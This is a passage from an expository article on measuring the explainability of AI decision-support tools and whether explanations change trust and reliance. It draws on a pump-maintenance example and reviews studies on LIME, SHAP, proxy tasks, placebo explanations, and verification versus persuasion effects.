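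An accurate expectation of how often the AI is right also doesn't help her identify which pumps it is wrong about. She could give every recommendation an 80% chance of being right, be correct on average, and have no idea which ones are wrong. Guo and colleagues make this point about the law-school questions. People lost so little from following the AI at the wrong rate that adjusting their general trust in it would probably not have helped much. The researchers suggest that explanations should instead show when the AI tends to be right or wrong.

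Researchers could ask for a probability for each pump instead of one overall figure, but people don't always turn probabilities into sensible decisions. In the experiment on re-arrest, participants gave both a probability and a yes-or-no prediction, and no consistent rule connected the two. Guo and colleagues found that the participants did better with the probabilities than with the decisions.

The right decision also depends on the costs. If the technician correctly believes that a "delay" recommendation has an 80% chance of being right, her trust is calibrated. But with the costs above, delaying would lose 2 on average and doing maintenance would lose 0.8, so she should still reject the advice.

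## Measuring explainability

In the pump example, operator B's main problem was following the tool's recommendations for the wrong pumps. An explanation could help if it let B recognise a bad recommendation. But researchers who call a tool explainable may have measured any of four things, and a tool can do well on one and badly on the others.

### Four things called explainability

Some researchers mean that the model is simple enough for a person to inspect. Others mean fidelity, which is how accurately an explanation describes what the model computed. Others ask users how satisfied they are with the explanation, or test whether it helped them understand the tool. For the technician's pump tool, the four might look like this:

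| Property | Question about the pump tool | Possible measure |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectable model | Can the technician work through the calculation herself? | How often she gets the model's answer by hand, and how long it takes |
| Fidelity | Did vibration really drive the recommendation? | How much the output changes when an ordinary vibration reading replaces the real one |
| Satisfaction | Does she find the explanation clear and sufficient? | Her rating from 1 to 7 |
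| Understanding | Does she know how the tool will behave? | How often she predicts its recommendation for new readings |

These measures can give different results for the same screen. If the tool runs on a neural network with thousands of adjustable numbers, a printout of them all would describe the model perfectly, but the technician would learn nothing from it. She may like the line "Vibration is high" even if vibration had no effect on the output. She may also complain about a cluttered chart but still learn from it which pumps the tool gets wrong.

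### Models that people can inspect

Idaho National Laboratory, a US Department of Energy lab, has compared simple and complex models on pump data from a nuclear plant. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Technology for Predictive Maintenance*, Walker, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) use three criteria for a transparent model. Simulatability means a person can think through the whole model. Decomposability means someone can explain each input, parameter and calculation. Algorithmic transparency means the user can follow the process from input to output.

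A decision tree with three yes-or-no questions about a pump meets all three criteria. But each extra level can double the number of end points, so a tree with 20 levels can have over a million, too many for anyone to think through. Researchers can compare two trees by counting levels or rules, but counting doesn't work across different kinds of model. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, ask how to compare a model that uses few features (input variables) with one that uses few example cases.

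Walker and colleagues tested engineers' common assumption that a simple model must be less accurate. They compared how well a decision tree and a neural network detected waterbox fouling, in which grass and debris restrict the flow of cooling water. They measured recall, the share of fouling cases that a model catches. When the training data contained equal numbers of healthy and fouling records, median recall was 0.98 for the decision tree and 0.97 for the neural network. With five healthy records for every fouling record, it fell to 0.82 for the neural network and 0.00 for the tree, because the tree labelled nearly everything healthy.

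The plant's data contained about four times as many healthy records as fouling records, so the tree matched the neural network only after the researchers discarded most of the healthy ones. Recall is also unaffected by false alarms, so a model that classified every pump as fouled would still score 1.

### How LIME and SHAP rank the readings

When a model is too complex to inspect, designers can add a post-hoc explanation, which software computes from the trained model. Two common methods are LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) and SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations). Both score how much each feature contributed to a particular output.

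The laboratory built both into VIPER, a program that diagnoses faults in a nuclear plant's circulating-water pumps. In one example from Walker and colleagues, the model diagnosed waterbox fouling, and LIME ranked "DT" as the most important reading because it was above 14.59°F. DT stands for differential temperature, the change in water temperature between intake and outlet. It usually rises when debris restricts the flow, so this explanation gives an engineer something to check.

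LIME creates many slightly altered copies of the pump's readings and runs the model on each. It then fits a much simpler model to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original readings. The importance scores come from this simple model, so they are only as good as its approximation of the complex model around those readings, and they may not apply to another pump.

SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff fairly among players. Here the players are the readings, and the payoff is the difference between the model's output for this pump and its average output. Suppose a model uses only differential temperature and motor current:

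| Readings available to the model | Estimated probability of fouling |
|---|---|
| Neither | 20% |
| Differential temperature only | 60% |
| Motor current only | 30% |
| Both | 90% |

Differential temperature adds 40 percentage points if it comes first and 60 if it comes after motor current, so its SHAP value is the average, 50. Motor current adds 10 or 30, for an average of 20. Together the two readings account for the whole rise from 20% to 90%. With more readings, SHAP averages over every possible order or estimates that average from a sample of orders. Most models can't run with a reading missing, so the software fills the gap with values from other records, and the scores depend partly on which records it uses.

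Both methods describe the model rather than the pump. *Demonstration and Evaluation of Explainable and Trustworthy Predictive Technology for Condition-based Maintenance* (Walker, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes a case in which a neural network and a random forest, which combines the answers of many decision trees, both correctly diagnosed a fault in a pump's diffuser. LIME ranked a bearing temperature first for the random forest. For the neural network, it ranked differential temperature first, as evidence against the correct diagnosis.

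Both rankings may be faithful, since two models can reach the same answer in different ways. But an engineer would be wrong to treat either ranking as evidence of what damaged the pump.

### Testing fidelity

A common way to test a ranking of features by importance is to remove the top features and measure how much the model's output changes. Suppose a model gives a pump a 90% probability of fouling, and the explanation ranks differential temperature first and vibration last. Researchers replace the differential temperature with a typical value from healthy pumps and run the model again. If the probability falls to 35%, while replacing vibration lowers it only to 88%, the ranking fits the model's behaviour. To evaluate LIME or SHAP in general, researchers repeat this for many pumps and check whether removing the top features changes the output more than removing random ones.

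This test can mislead when two readings carry the same information. In an example from VIPER, a bearing temperature and the motor's stator temperature rose and fell together. If a model can use either, replacing only one may hardly change the output, so both will look unimportant. Researchers can detect this by replacing both at once.

Removing features can also create combinations of readings that no real pump would produce, such as the differential temperature of a clean waterbox with the motor current of a clogged one. A model can give strange outputs for such inputs, so a big change in the output may only mean that the combination was unlike its training data.

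Models can perform badly on unfamiliar data. Walker and colleagues trained a random forest to predict a motor's temperature from records with a differential temperature of up to 15°F, then tested it on records with larger differentials. Its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value for 43% of the test records closest to the training data and only 4% of the furthest.

Researchers can avoid impossible inputs by retraining the model without the feature. But the retrained model may have learned to use other readings instead, so the result is weak evidence about the original model.

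Researchers can also test an explanation method on a model whose workings they already know. If the model's formula includes only differential temperature and motor current, an explanation that ranks vibration first is wrong. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of methods for explaining language-processing models, describes the fidelity of feature rankings as very hard to measure and lists this kind of test among the common strategies. A method that passes may still fail on a neural network, where nobody knows the right ranking.

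There is also a trade-off between fidelity and simplicity, which *Explaining Explanations* (2018) describes as a choice between a model that people can interpret and a less interpretable one that behaves more like the original. The technician's screen names only the most influential reading. If vibration contributed 30 of the 70 percentage points and bearing temperature 25, the line about vibration is accurate but omits more than half of what produced the recommendation.

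### Goodness, satisfaction and mental models

Fidelity tests don't require users. In *Metrics for Explainable AI*, Hoffman and colleagues proposed several measures that involve people's judgement. One is a goodness checklist, which independent judges use to evaluate an explanation outside the setting where people would use it. The judges should not be the system's developers, who are poorly placed to assess their own explanations.

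Another measure is a satisfaction scale for people who have used the tool. Hoffman and colleagues define satisfaction as the degree to which users feel that they understand the system. The technician may feel this after reading "Vibration is high", while an engineer using the checklist might reject the same explanation because it doesn't state what a normal reading would be.

*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) reports that Hoffman and colleagues checked the satisfaction questions for content validity, meaning whether the questions suit the construct they are meant to measure. This check is evidence that the scale measures satisfaction, but it does not show that satisfied users understand the tool.

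To find out whether a user understands a tool, researchers have to test her mental model of it. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* found in 2019 that few studies had done this directly, and that those few had used self-reports or interviews. Some studies used ratings of mental workload as an indirect measure, but a person can find a tool effortless because she has misunderstood it.

Self-reports of understanding are also unreliable. Shymanski and colleagues cite an experiment by Chromik and colleagues in which people who had received inadequate explanations thought they understood the system. They rated their understanding lower after being tested on it. Researchers who collect ratings before the test may therefore report more understanding than those who collect them afterwards, even with the same users and explanations.

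### Tasks that test understanding

Researchers can set the technician several tasks, each of which tests a different part of her understanding:

| Task | What she does | What a high score suggests | How she could score well without understanding the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward prediction | Predicts the tool's recommendation for new readings | She can anticipate its outputs | By judging the pumps herself, if the tool is usually right |
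| Counterfactual | States what would have to change for the tool to recommend something else | She knows which readings matter and by how much | By repeating a threshold shown on the screen, if it happens to be the right one |
| Error detection | Flags wrong recommendations or explanations | She can tell when the tool has failed | By relying on her own experience, or by flagging everything |

Doshi-Velez and Kim define the first two tasks and mention identifying errors as a practical goal for explanations. In forward prediction, the right answer is whatever the tool would recommend, even if the tool is wrong. If the tool is right 80% of the time, a technician who could diagnose every pump perfectly but knew nothing about the tool would still predict 80% of its outputs. Researchers therefore need to include plenty of cases in which the tool errs, and to compare the scores of participants who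 saw explanations with the scores of those who didn't.

Researchers can easily check a technician's counterfactual answer by changing the readings as she suggests and running the model again. This can expose a misunderstanding about LIME. In the VIPER example, 14.59°F was the edge of a range that LIME used to describe the differential temperature, and the diagnosis may not change at that point, so a technician who answers "below 14.59" has read the explanation correctly but may still be wrong about the model.

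Error detection is closest to what operator B needed. As with RAIR and RSR, it has to be judged on two rates together, here the share of wrong recommendations a person flags and the share of correct ones. A technician who flags 8 of 10 wrong recommendations can tell good advice from bad quite well if she also flags only 9 of 90 correct ones. If she flags 72 of the 90, she can't tell them apart at all, because she is flagging 80% of both.

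### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations by who takes part and how realistic the task is. A functionally grounded evaluation has no human participants. Researchers calculate a proxy for the quality of an explanation, such as the number of rules in a model or the result of a removal test.

In a human-grounded evaluation, people do a simplified task. For example, online volunteers might predict the tool's recommendations for imaginary pumps with three readings each. Recruiting them is cheap and easy, and the researchers can control how hard the task is.

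An application-grounded evaluation involves the people who would use the tool, doing their actual job or a close approximation. Technicians would use real pump records to decide whether to perform maintenance, with and without explanations. Doshi-Velez and Kim also recommend comparing these explanations with ones written by people. If a note from a colleague helps the technician much more than LIME does, LIME's explanations could be much better.

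The simpler evaluations are useful only if their results carry over to real work, but few researchers check whether they do. In 2017, Doshi-Velez and Kim listed the choice of good proxies as an open problem. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* reports that application-grounded evaluation is rare in language-processing research because it takes so much time. *From Explanation to Trust*, a November 2025 doctoral thesis that uses all three levels of evaluation, finds that studies still rely largely on subjective assessments of explanations.

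### When proxies give the wrong answer

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested whether results from a simplified task carry over to decisions. They showed people 24 photographs of meals and a simulated AI that judged whether the fat content was above a given percentage. The AI judged 75% of the meals correctly.

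Each participant who received explanations saw two kinds. One showed four photographs of meals that the AI treated as similar, and the other listed the main ingredients it had recognised. In the proxy task, 183 people were told the true fat content and had to predict the AI's answer. In the decision task, 102 other people judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 65 saw the AI's recommendations with explanations, 19 saw recommendations alone and 18 had no AI.

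| Result | Predicting the AI's answer | Making the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Trust with example photographs (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.44 |
| Trust with ingredient lists (1 to 5) | 3.40 | 3.68 |
| Explanation that most people preferred | Examples (62%) | Ingredients (63%) |
| Correct when the AI erred, with examples | 40% | 63% |
| Correct when the AI erred, with ingredients | 41% | 48% |

A designer who ran only the proxy task would have concluded from the ratings that people prefer examples, and from the prediction scores that both kinds of explanation work equally well. In the decision task, people preferred the ingredient lists and trusted them more, but corrected more of the AI's errors with the examples. A designer who relied on the decision task's ratings would therefore have chosen the explanation that was worse at exposing errors, whereas the proxy task's ratings happened to favour the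 better one.

Overall accuracy would not have helped much either, because it obscures a gap of 15 percentage points on the cases where the AI was wrong. When the AI was right, people were correct 78% of the time with examples and 81% with ingredients. The AI was right three times out of four, so the overall figures come to about 74% and 73%.

Participants also did poorly on the proxy task. They knew the true fat content, so they could have scored 75% by always predicting that the AI would be right. Their average was 64%, which suggests they learned little about when the AI would fail. A proxy task on which people did better might have predicted the decisions more accurately.

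Buçinca and colleagues suspect that mental effort explains the reversal. Participants in the proxy task had to study the explanations and rated the ingredient lists as more demanding. In the decision task, they could skip the explanation and accept the recommendation. A list of ingredients may also have made the AI look competent. This is plausible, but the study did not measure how much attention people paid to the explanations.

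The researchers also asked 11 people, mostly graduate students, to make the same decisions while thinking aloud. Eight preferred the examples, as most people had in the proxy task. Talking about each explanation may have made them study it more closely. If so, thinking aloud, a common method for studying how people use an interface, changes how they use it. However, the sample was small and differed from the online groups, so thinking aloud may not explain the result.

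Buçinca and colleagues repeated both online experiments with almost the same set-up and got the same main results. But the experiments covered only one simulated AI, one topic and two styles of explanation. They show that proxy tasks can mislead, but not how often.

### Satisfying explanations that teach nothing

In a more recent experiment, Shymanski and colleagues tested whether satisfaction ratings can distinguish a useful explanation from an empty one. They asked 189 people to choose the ages at which fictional Americans should claim their Social Security pensions to get the largest total payout. Everybody practised on ten scenarios and saw the best age after each answer. One group also received informative explanations, another received placebic ones, which look like explanations but add no information, and a third received none. All three groups then took a test of ten new scenarios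 without help.

Users rated the informative and placebic explanations as equally satisfying, but those who read the informative ones made smaller errors in the test than the placebic group, which did no better than the group without explanations. With 63 people in each group, the study could have missed a small difference in satisfaction, but the ratings clearly did not show that the placebic explanations were empty.

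The evidence that the informative explanations were better than none is weaker and depends on how the researchers scored the answers. Participants who saw these explanations earned significantly larger bonuses, but the difference in average error was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.073). Participants lost a quarter of the bonus for each year they were off, so a choice four years off earned nothing, the same as one eight years off.

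The researchers also wrote the explanations themselves. Because the tool's answers were always correct, the test can't distinguish people who understood the tool from people who had only learned how pensions work. For a tool that makes mistakes, researchers would need to test understanding of the tool and knowledge of the subject separately.

### The "Digital Thermometer" error

Language models can now turn a chart into several paragraphs of explanation, which adds another step where errors can occur. Walker and colleagues tested this in 2024 by giving a LIME chart from VIPER to CogVLM2, a vision-language model that gives text answers to questions about images. They cut off part of the chart's title to see whether the model could fill it in.

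The model restored the title and correctly identified motor current as the reading that contributed most to a "healthy" diagnosis. But it expanded "DT" as "Digital Thermometer" here and as "Decision Tree" in a description of another VIPER screen. It also gave inconsistent descriptions of the LIME chart, naming first the inboard bearing temperature and then the stator temperature as the most important sign of an unhealthy pump.

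The laboratory does not mention either wrong expansion in its discussion of these outputs. It lists other mistakes, such as one where the model described a screen panel that did not exist, yet the report's summary describes all areas and plots as correctly interpreted. If specialists in the system can overlook such an error in fluent text, a new hire probably can too.

An experienced technician would know what DT means, but a new hire who believed the description might inspect a thermometer instead of looking for debris. The laboratory did not test whether the description satisfied or misled anyone. But most participants in its usability study said they used the feature rankings to verify the diagnosis, so a false description of a ranking could undermine that check.

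Most of the usual measures would miss the error. LIME could get a perfect score on a removal test, because the mistake arose after LIME had finished. The new hire might rate the text as highly satisfying. She might even do well at forward prediction, since she can learn that a high DT occurs with fouling without knowing what DT is. Asking her what could make DT rise would reveal the problem immediately.

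Better context would probably help. In another of the laboratory's tests, a language model without reference material expanded "CWS" as "Condensate Water System". It correctly answered "Circulating Water System" when given a passage from a technical report on the plant, but answered "Criticality Warning System" when given a passage about a different system with the same initials. A plant could supply its own glossary, but somebody would have to make sure the model received the right one.

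The laboratory also tried to check generated text automatically. Its software splits an answer into individual claims and compares them with a reference document:

factual score = claims supported by the reference / all claims

An answer with 19 supported claims and the unsupported claim "Digital Thermometer" would score 0.95, because the formula gives every claim the same weight. Leaving out something important doesn't lower the score. The checker also makes mistakes. In a test on general questions about maintenance, people disagreed with 23% of the claims it marked as supported.

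Even a perfect factual score would not establish fidelity. The statement "A high differential temperature is a sign of fouling" is true of these pumps and would match the reference document, but it would be a false explanation of a diagnosis the model had based on motor current.

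## Testing whether explanations change trust and reliance

A technician can understand a faithful explanation and still treat the tool as before. To find out whether an explanation changes trust or reliance, researchers have to compare people who see it with similar people who don't. The result depends a lot on what the second group sees instead.

### Four versions of the screen

Suppose researchers randomly assign technicians to four versions of the pump screen. All the technicians judge the same pumps from the same readings, and those who get advice get the same advice.

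| Version | Text below the readings |
|---|---|
| No advice | None |
| Advice alone | "Perform maintenance now." |
| Advice with explanation | "Perform maintenance now. Vibration has risen by half since May and is now above this pump's limit." |
| Advice with placebo | "Perform maintenance now. The tool has analysed this pump's readings and compared them with its maintenance records." |

Comparing advice alone with no advice measures the effect of the recommendation. Researchers who compare only explained advice with no advice will credit the explanation with this effect too, which can greatly overstate its benefit. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled experiments on classification tasks from 27 articles. People with explained advice did better than people with no support, but explanations added only a small gain over advice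 alone. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the true gain may be even smaller. The type of explanation made no significant difference.

Comparing the explanation with advice alone measures the effect of everything the designers added, including the information about vibration, the extra reading time and the impression that the tool has reasons. The placebo is as long as the explanation but uninformative, like the placebic explanations in the pension experiment. If trust rises as much with the placebo as with the explanation, the information about vibration did not cause the increase.

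Few studies compare real explanations with a placebo. The survey *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) cites eight studies in which explanations increased trust and six that could not confirm an increase. Only two of these 14 appear to have used a placebo, in both cases randomly generated explanations, and both found that real explanations increased trust. But a random explanation may contradict the advice, which would lower trust in the placebo group and make the real explanation look better than it is. A fairer placebo is a sentence that is true but gives no useful information.

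*Can AI Help Explain AI?* tested explanations written by a language model but did not include a placebo. The explanations still raised perceived understanding and trust after the researchers left out those that explicitly praised the model's performance. But the remaining explanations all shared the same structure, fluency and framing, so equally fluent text with no content might have raised ratings as much. The effect also varied widely. People who gave low ratings without an explanation gained the most, perhaps partly because they had the most room to rise, and a substantial minority gave the same or lower ratings with one.

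The content of the advice-alone version can also affect whether an explanation appears to help. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal and colleagues added a confidence score to the recommendation in this version, because most models can produce one. An explanation that works better than "perform maintenance now" may not work better than "perform maintenance now (84% sure)", which takes two seconds to read.

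### Checking that people took in the explanation

If the explanation has no effect, technicians may have read it and found it useless, or they may never have looked at it. A manipulation check helps tell these cases apart. Researchers could ask technicians which reading the tool named for the last pump, or use one of the tests of understanding, such as asking them to predict the tool's next recommendation.

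In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to guess a model's output before they saw it. People who could see the formula of a simple model guessed more accurately than the others. Seeing the formula did not affect how closely people later followed the model, but the researchers knew from the guesses that this was not because nobody had understood it.

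Bansal and colleagues asked people how they had used the AI. In the answers they analysed, 42% of participants mentioned using the explanations, but only 17 people (5%) described using them to check the AI's reasoning. These percentages are rough lower limits because they miss anyone who used an explanation without mentioning it.

A manipulation check should come after the trust questionnaire. A technician who has just answered three questions about the explanation will probably guess what the study is about and may rate the tool accordingly.

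### Why higher trust is not a success by itself

*Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* pooled 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation, on average, between explainability and trust. But a plant doesn't benefit if technicians trust the tool more when it is wrong.

Here is an invented result for a tool that is right about 80% of pumps:

| Screen | Trust rating (1 to 7) | Followed correct advice | Followed wrong advice | Correct decisions |
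|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | 4.5 | 70% | 50% | 66% |
| Explanation A | 5.2 | 80% | 60% | 72% |
| Explanation B | 4.5 | 80% | 40% | 76% |

With explanation A, technicians follow both correct and wrong advice 10 percentage points more often, so they have become no better at telling the two apart. A supervisor could have achieved the same effect by telling them to listen to the tool more. Explanation A would still look like a success in a paper that reported only trust, reliance and accuracy, because all three rise. Accuracy rises only because the tool is usually right. If it were right half the time, accuracy would be 60% both with advice alone and with explanation A.

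Explanation B does not change technicians' trust, but it makes them follow correct advice more often and wrong advice less often, which is what plant managers would want from an explanation.

Statisticians call this difference an interaction, because the effect of the explanation depends on whether the advice is correct:

interaction = change in following correct advice − change in following wrong advice

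This difference is 10 − 10 = 0 percentage points for explanation A and 10 − (−10) = 20 percentage points for explanation B. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) makes a similar comparison in one of its hypotheses, which predicts that explanations given when trust is low will make people reject correct advice less often without an equal increase in how often they accept wrong advice.

Researchers have to test the interaction between explanations and advice correctness directly. A significant effect for wrong advice and a non-significant one for correct advice do not show that the two effects differ, since the estimates may be almost the same size.

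The result can also depend on whether the analysis uses percentage points or odds. Suppose an explanation raises the rate at which technicians follow correct advice from 90% to 95%, and the rate at which they follow wrong advice from 50% to 60%. In percentage points, the increase is larger for wrong advice, so the explanation appears to hurt discrimination. But many statistical models of yes-or-no decisions use odds. The odds of following correct advice rise from 9 to 19, a factor of 2.1, while those for wrong advice rise from 1 to 1.5, so the explanation appears to help. Percentage points are easier to defend here because they determine how many pumps technicians get right.

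The same test works for trust if people rate each recommendation separately. A good explanation should raise trust in correct recommendations and lower it in wrong ones. A single questionnaire at the end cannot detect this because it averages over both.

### Does trust explain the change in reliance?

Some researchers also claim that an explanation changed reliance because it changed trust. They call trust a mediator, and in a simple linear model the claim splits the explanation's effect into two parts:

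total effect = direct effect + (effect of explanation on trust × effect of trust on reliance)

Suppose an explanation exposes some of the tool's errors and so directly lowers acceptance of wrong advice by 6 percentage points. It also raises trust by half a point, and each point of trust raises that acceptance by 12 percentage points. The total effect is −6 + 0.5 × 12 = 0. A team that compared only acceptance rates with and without the explanation would conclude that it had no effect.

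*Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) reports an online experiment in which 200 people classified prices with an AI's help, either with or without an explanation of which features had influenced the AI. The researchers counted how often people gave up a correct first answer for wrong advice. The transparency that explanations created directly reduced these mistakes. But it also raised trust in the AI's competence and led people to hold the AI more responsible, and both of these effects increased the mistakes. The study did not find comparable effects for correct advice.

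A correlation between trust and reliance is not enough to establish that explanations change reliance by changing trust. Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024), in *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians’ Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, asked 28 clinicians to diagnose breast scans with an AI and, for each scan, to rate their trust in the AI and their agreement with it. The two ratings correlated at 0.85. But adding explanations did not significantly change trust, so explanations could hardly have affected agreement through trust.

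Agreement with an AI may also influence trust in it. A clinician who has already spotted a malignant tumour will agree with an AI that reports one, and may trust it more as a result. Rezaeian and colleagues interpret their correlation as a sign that agreement with the AI matters in forming trust.

The price experiment randomly assigned who saw an explanation, so differences in trust between the groups were probably due to the explanation. But it did not randomly assign how much people trusted the AI, so a correlation between trust and mistakes would not show that trust caused the mistakes. People who knew little about prices may have trusted the AI more and also given up their own answers more easily, which would make trust look like a cause of mistakes even if it had no effect.

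If researchers measure trust before the decision, they at least know which came first. They can also vary trust separately, for example by telling half the technicians in each group that the tool was right about 19 of the last 20 pumps and the other half that it was right about 15 of them. This method is still imperfect, because a better track record is a good reason to follow the tool regardless of how technicians feel about it.

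### Two accounts of what explanations do

Researchers disagree about why explanations help only sometimes. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of doing the task themselves, checking the AI's answer, or accepting it unchecked, which takes no effort. In their view, an explanation reduces over-reliance if it makes checking much easier.

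On the persuasion account, an explanation makes people agree with the AI whether or not it is right, because a reason sounds convincing or because an AI that gives reasons seems competent. The accounts differ mainly in what they predict for wrong advice:

| | Verification | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting wrong advice | Falls if the explanation exposes the error cheaply | Rises |
| Accepting correct advice | Rises or stays the same | Rises |
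| Effect of a convincing placebo | None | Similar to a real explanation |
| Effect of a larger reward for correct answers | More checking, so fewer errors accepted | No clear prediction |

### Evidence for persuasion

Bansal and colleagues tested explanations on three tasks, with about 100 online participants in each group. Participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or negative, or answered the law-school questions that Guo and colleagues later reanalysed. The researchers chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people working alone (84% for the reviews and 65% for the law questions). For the reviews, the explanation highlighted the text that supported the AI's answer. For the law questions, it was a short argument written by one of the researchers.

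On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time, compared with 89% when they saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and 88% when they also saw highlights for that answer. Adding explanations to the confidence score did not significantly improve accuracy in any of the tasks.

These averages combined effects in opposite directions. On the beer reviews and law questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Such effects can easily cancel out or nearly so. If an AI is right 84% of the time, a gain of 1 percentage point when it is right and a loss of 5 when it is wrong leave a net gain of only 0.04 points (0.84 × 1 − 0.16 × 5). However, the split by correctness was a follow-up analysis, and the study's hypotheses concerned overall accuracy.

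The book reviews were an exception, as explaining the AI's answer improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could easily see the AI's mistakes on these reviews and learned to ignore it, since they found out after every review whether they had been right. In a sample of written answers, 30% of participants in the book task said they had mostly ignored the AI, compared with 11% in the law task. This suggests that persuasion works best on people who can't judge the case well themselves.

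The researchers also tried a screen that highlighted evidence for a second answer when the AI's confidence was low. People agreed with the AI less often in these cases, but their overall accuracy did not improve.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found a similar gap between confidence and accuracy. Participants answered questions alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then its explanation. They were right 37.0% of the time at first, 49.8% after the AI's answer and 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence rose even though the explanation had not made them more accurate. Judging from its test statistics, the study had only about 27 participants. The explanation also always came after people had had a chance to revise their answers, so it had less opportunity to change anything than it would on an ordinary screen.

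In the fact-checking experiment in *Show me the evidence* (2026), people who trusted the AI more used its explanations more often (*r* = 0.26) and the underlying evidence less often (*r* = −0.29). One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". If trust reduces checking, an explanation that raises trust may discourage the checks it was meant to support. But the correlations are weak, each accounting for less than a tenth of the variation, and they don't establish that trust caused people to skip the evidence.

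### Evidence for verification

Vasconcelos and colleagues used mazes in their experiments because they could make a maze harder without requiring special knowledge. Participants had to find the real exit among four. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. When the AI gave an explanation, the screen also highlighted its path through the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, this path went through a wall.

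In small and medium mazes, explanations did not clearly change how often people accepted wrong suggestions. In the largest mazes, with 85 people in each group, those shown the path as an explanation accepted fewer wrong suggestions. In an exploratory analysis, they were also more accurate overall, so they had not simply rejected more advice, right or wrong.

This fits the verification account. Solving a small maze takes about as little effort as checking a path, but in a large maze, checking the path for a crossed wall is much quicker than solving it. The evidence that difficulty matters is weaker than it looks, though. On the scale of the researchers' statistical model, the reduction was 0.92 in medium mazes (95% interval −0.31 to 2.08) and 1.74 in large ones (0.89 to 2.76). These intervals overlap so much that the effect may have been similar in medium and large mazes.

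The comparison with written explanations is more convincing. Another 170 people received the same path as a list of directions, such as "left, up, right". They accepted more wrong suggestions than people who saw the highlighted path, in both medium and large mazes. Both groups had the same information, so the difference must come from the presentation, most likely from the effort of tracing the directions through the maze. If the mere presence of an explanation were persuasive, the written directions should also have increased over-reliance compared with no explanation, but they did not.

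At the other extreme, the researchers coloured the path blue after it crossed a wall. Nobody who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion, but only 15 people saw it. In another experiment with 114 people, raising the bonus for each correct maze from $0.01 to $0.50 also reduced over-reliance, as the verification account predicts.

Mazes are a best case for explanations because a path that reaches an exit without crossing a wall proves that the exit is right. Few workplace explanations can prove that the AI's answer is right. For example, the technician can confirm that vibration is above the limit, but the bearing may still be undamaged.

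### When explanations make no clear difference

In *An Empirical Study on Automation Transparency* (Rajabiyazdi, Jamieson and Quispe, 2021), 24 chemical-engineering students did a maintenance task in which they judged whether a valve, pump or cooler was working normally, malfunctioning slightly or failing. A decision aid gave its own estimate. Each student used four screens: one showed no explanation, one showed the weights of the most important sensor readings, one showed the rules behind the estimate, and one showed both weights and rules. The researchers varied the order of the screens between students, so practice and fatigue should not have favoured any one screen.

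They found no significant effect on trust, workload, confidence, response time or the use of correct advice. They also found none on the rejection of wrong advice, but each student saw only two wrong estimates per screen. The odds of rejecting a wrong estimate were 1.43 times as high with weights as without an explanation. The reported standard error gives a 95% interval from about 0.6 to 3.4, so the weights could have considerably lowered those odds or more than tripled them.

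The verification account gives a reason to expect little effect here. The researchers had taught the students to read five sensor values, compare them with thresholds and calculate the answer. Students who did this could judge the estimate without the explanation, so it saved them little work. The students also reported which sensors they had used in each case. These reports helped confirm that they weren't guessing, but did not show whether they had read the explanation.

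In the study by Rezaeian and colleagues, 28 clinicians diagnosed ten scans without AI and then ten with each of four versions of an AI system. The first version gave only a diagnosis, and the next three added, in turn, probabilities, the tumour's location, and areas of low and high confidence around it. Trust did not differ significantly between the versions. Accuracy was about 74% with the diagnosis alone and about 7 percentage points lower with each of the two most detailed versions. The clinicians also found the most detailed version harder to understand and took longer with it.

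This is a reason not to assume that more detail helps specialists, but the cause is uncertain. Every clinician saw the versions in the same order, so fatigue by the fourth or fifth set of scans could also explain the decline. The paper also does not report separate results for correct and wrong advice, so the clinicians may have followed more of the AI's errors, as the persuasion account predicts, or rejected more of its correct diagnoses. They agreed with the AI least when using the most detailed version, which suggests that they rejected more correct diagnoses.

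The clinicians trusted every version of the AI 0.75 to 0.94 points more than they had trusted AI before the experiment. However, they had earlier rated AI systems in their field generally, so the difference partly reflects a change of question.

The experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest another reason detail can do harm. In the first, 1,250 people estimated the prices of New York apartments, most of them with a model's help. The model used either two or eight features, and people either saw its formula or didn't. The researchers chose the apartments so that, in all but one case, every group with a model saw the same prediction.

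The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model's estimate was far too high because it gave a lot of weight to bathrooms. People who could see the formula corrected this error less than people who couldn't. The difference almost vanished in another experiment, where the researchers added a note pointing out unusual apartments. This suggests that people who saw the formula probably overlooked the odd number of bathrooms because they had too much else to read, not because the formula persuaded them. A technician looking at a screen full of model weights could miss a strange reading in the same way.

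### How much of the disagreement comes from the measures

Some of these results seem to conflict because researchers measured different things. The first apartment experiment alone could have supported four headlines:

| What the researchers measured | Effect of showing the formula |
|---|---|
| Predicting the model's output | Better, if the model had only two features |
| Confidence in the model's predictions | Higher for the visible two-feature model than for the hidden eight-feature one |
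| Following the model on ordinary apartments | No significant difference between those same two models |
| Correcting the error on the last apartment | Worse |

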